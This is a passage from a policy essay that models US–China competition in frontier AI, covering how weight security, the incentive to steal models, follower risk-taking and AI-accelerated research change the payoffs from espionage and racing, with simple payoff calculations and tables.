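Earlier work on races supports part of this argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to develop a technology that could cause a disaster for both. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and stop racing if it is high, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Measures against theft often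 also hide a laboratory's progress, so they could undermine a mutual slowdown even if both sides wanted one.

However, a secure leader can also be more careful. If a follower can steal a new model and have it running in three months, a leader that spends four months testing its own copy may see the follower use the model first. If nobody could steal the weights, the leader could spend those four months on testing and still be three months ahead. Security therefore makes the lead more valuable, but it also reduces the leader's need to hurry once it is ahead.

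The effect of better security depends on how close the race is. A laboratory with a clear lead can use the extra time for testing, as long as it trusts its estimate of the gap. When the two sides are level, neither has time to spare, so better security mostly increases what each could win. But laboratories already working as fast as they can may not respond to a larger prize, in which case security would protect their models without making the race much worse.

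### Capable followers take more risks

A follower that can't steal may instead release or use a powerful technology before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states competing over a technology that could cause a disaster for both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use the risky technology until it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls when the follower draws level.

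A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why hostility and capability both matter. Suppose that a disaster costs each side 100 and that losing the race costs L. If the follower waits, it loses for certain. If it cuts corners, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses as before. It prefers to cut corners if

100 × d + L × (1 − w − d) < L

which simplifies to w > d × (100 − L) ÷ L. Let d be 0.1. Between moderate rivals, with L at 30, the follower needs about a 23% chance of winning before the gamble is worthwhile. Between bitter rivals, with L at 80, it needs only 2.5%. A capable follower with a 15% chance would therefore gamble against the bitter rival but not the moderate one, while a weak follower with a 2% chance would gamble against neither.

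A developer six or seven months behind is probably a capable follower in this sense, so today's Chinese laboratories could fit the dangerous case if relations became hostile enough. American laboratories would fit it just as well if China took the lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* partly supports this, since attitudes to risk alone did not explain why its trailing players took the unsafe course more often. Stafford and his co-authors warn that if states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer can tempt the states to go ahead, which offsets some of the safety benefit or even outweighs it.

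Parity is safer than a lead in some conditions and more dangerous in others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when states learn how capable their rivals are, those far apart in capability compete less, while those nearly level cut back drastically on safety to win. Sharing this information still lowers the risk overall, except in races where even a small advantage makes victory very likely.

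Spying therefore has a mixed effect. If an American agency broke into a Chinese laboratory to measure its progress and found a large lead, its government might relax. If it found the two countries level, both might take more risks once each knew how close the other was. A country that wanted to reduce the danger could also reveal some of its own progress, which would remove part of the reason to spy without giving away its methods.

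### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculations so far valued every month of progress equally, which may no longer be reasonable if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

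Benchmark scores, the main measurement, had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Adding models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Those developers may have been slower, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

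If everyone progresses twice as fast and the other terms stay the same, a month is worth $2 billion instead of $1 billion. The table compares the payoffs, again with p at 0.6 against American laboratories and 0.3 against Chinese ones.

| State of the race | China steals, normal pace | China steals, double pace | US steals, normal pace | US steals, double pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ahead by 7 months | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
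| Parity | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| China ahead by 7 months | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

If research moves twice as fast, both countries gain on balance from theft, whether one leads or they are level. The follower still has much more to gain, but the leader now has a reason to steal individual methods too. This result depends on k, the time a laboratory needs to rediscover a rival's method, staying at one month. If faster research also halved k, the payoffs at parity would be the same as before.

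The effect is larger still if only the leader speeds up. During a seven-month head start at double speed, the leader does work that would take the follower 14 months, so the gap becomes 14 months. China's payoff then rises from $2.5 billion to 0.6 × (14 − 3 + 1) − 0.5 = $6.7 billion, even if a month is worth only $1 billion. The leader's faster research also makes its security more important, and Anthropic seems to have thought so too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the aim was to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

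Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On that path, a month's lead would become more valuable as the race went on, and a thief that needed three months to use a stolen model could find the leader far ahead of it by then. Small secrets that a laboratory can use within days would become more attractive relative to huge files of weights. A short lead could also be worth more than a long one is now, so the gap in months would be a poorer guide to who wants to steal.

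### If habits change more slowly than the lead

The payoff rule assumes that each side responds to its incentives as soon as they change, but laws, companies and spy services may take years. The United States has had a rule against stealing trade secrets for companies since 2014, and its agencies have little known experience of getting foreign technology to commercial laboratories. Chinese companies have already built up ways of reaching American models and could keep using those methods if China took the lead.

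Suppose China is seven months ahead. If American agencies can pass on only a quarter of what a stolen model is worth, America's payoff falls to 0.3 × 0.25 × 5 − 0.5, or about −$0.1 billion. If Chinese thieves can use existing contacts and accounts, cutting the cost of an attempt from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion, China's payoff rises to $0.4 billion.

| China ahead by 7 months | US steals | China steals |
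|---|---|---|
| Both sides adapt fully | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| American rule blocks most of the benefit | −$0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Chinese thieves keep cheap access | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Both old habits persist | −$0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

In the last row, theft would still run from America to China even though China led. Old habits could therefore hide the effect of a new lead while they lasted. But theft would become worthwhile for the United States again once its agencies could pass on more than a third of the benefit, and an order letting them share stolen methods with laboratories doing military work might be enough. A larger Chinese lead could also make theft worthwhile. With a lead of 18 months, it would be worth $0.7 billion to the United States even if agencies could pass on only a quarter of the benefit.

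Policy would also change faster than security or espionage. A president can revise an order in a day, but Dean allows about a year to raise a laboratory's security from level 3 to level 5. That is longer than the seven-month lead in these examples, so a country could gain and lose the lead before it had finished securing its laboratories. Recruiting agents inside Chinese laboratories would probably take years, particularly if China restricted its researchers' travel.

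Companies can copy much sooner than governments can reorganise. xAI has already trained on a domestic leader's outputs, so American developers would probably start distilling a superior Chinese model within weeks if they could buy access to it. If China allowed the copying, it would be easy to miss because nobody would need false accounts. If Beijing barred American customers, an American trade in disguised accounts would probably emerge to meet the same demand. That trade would not require any change to the spy agencies or the rules that govern them.
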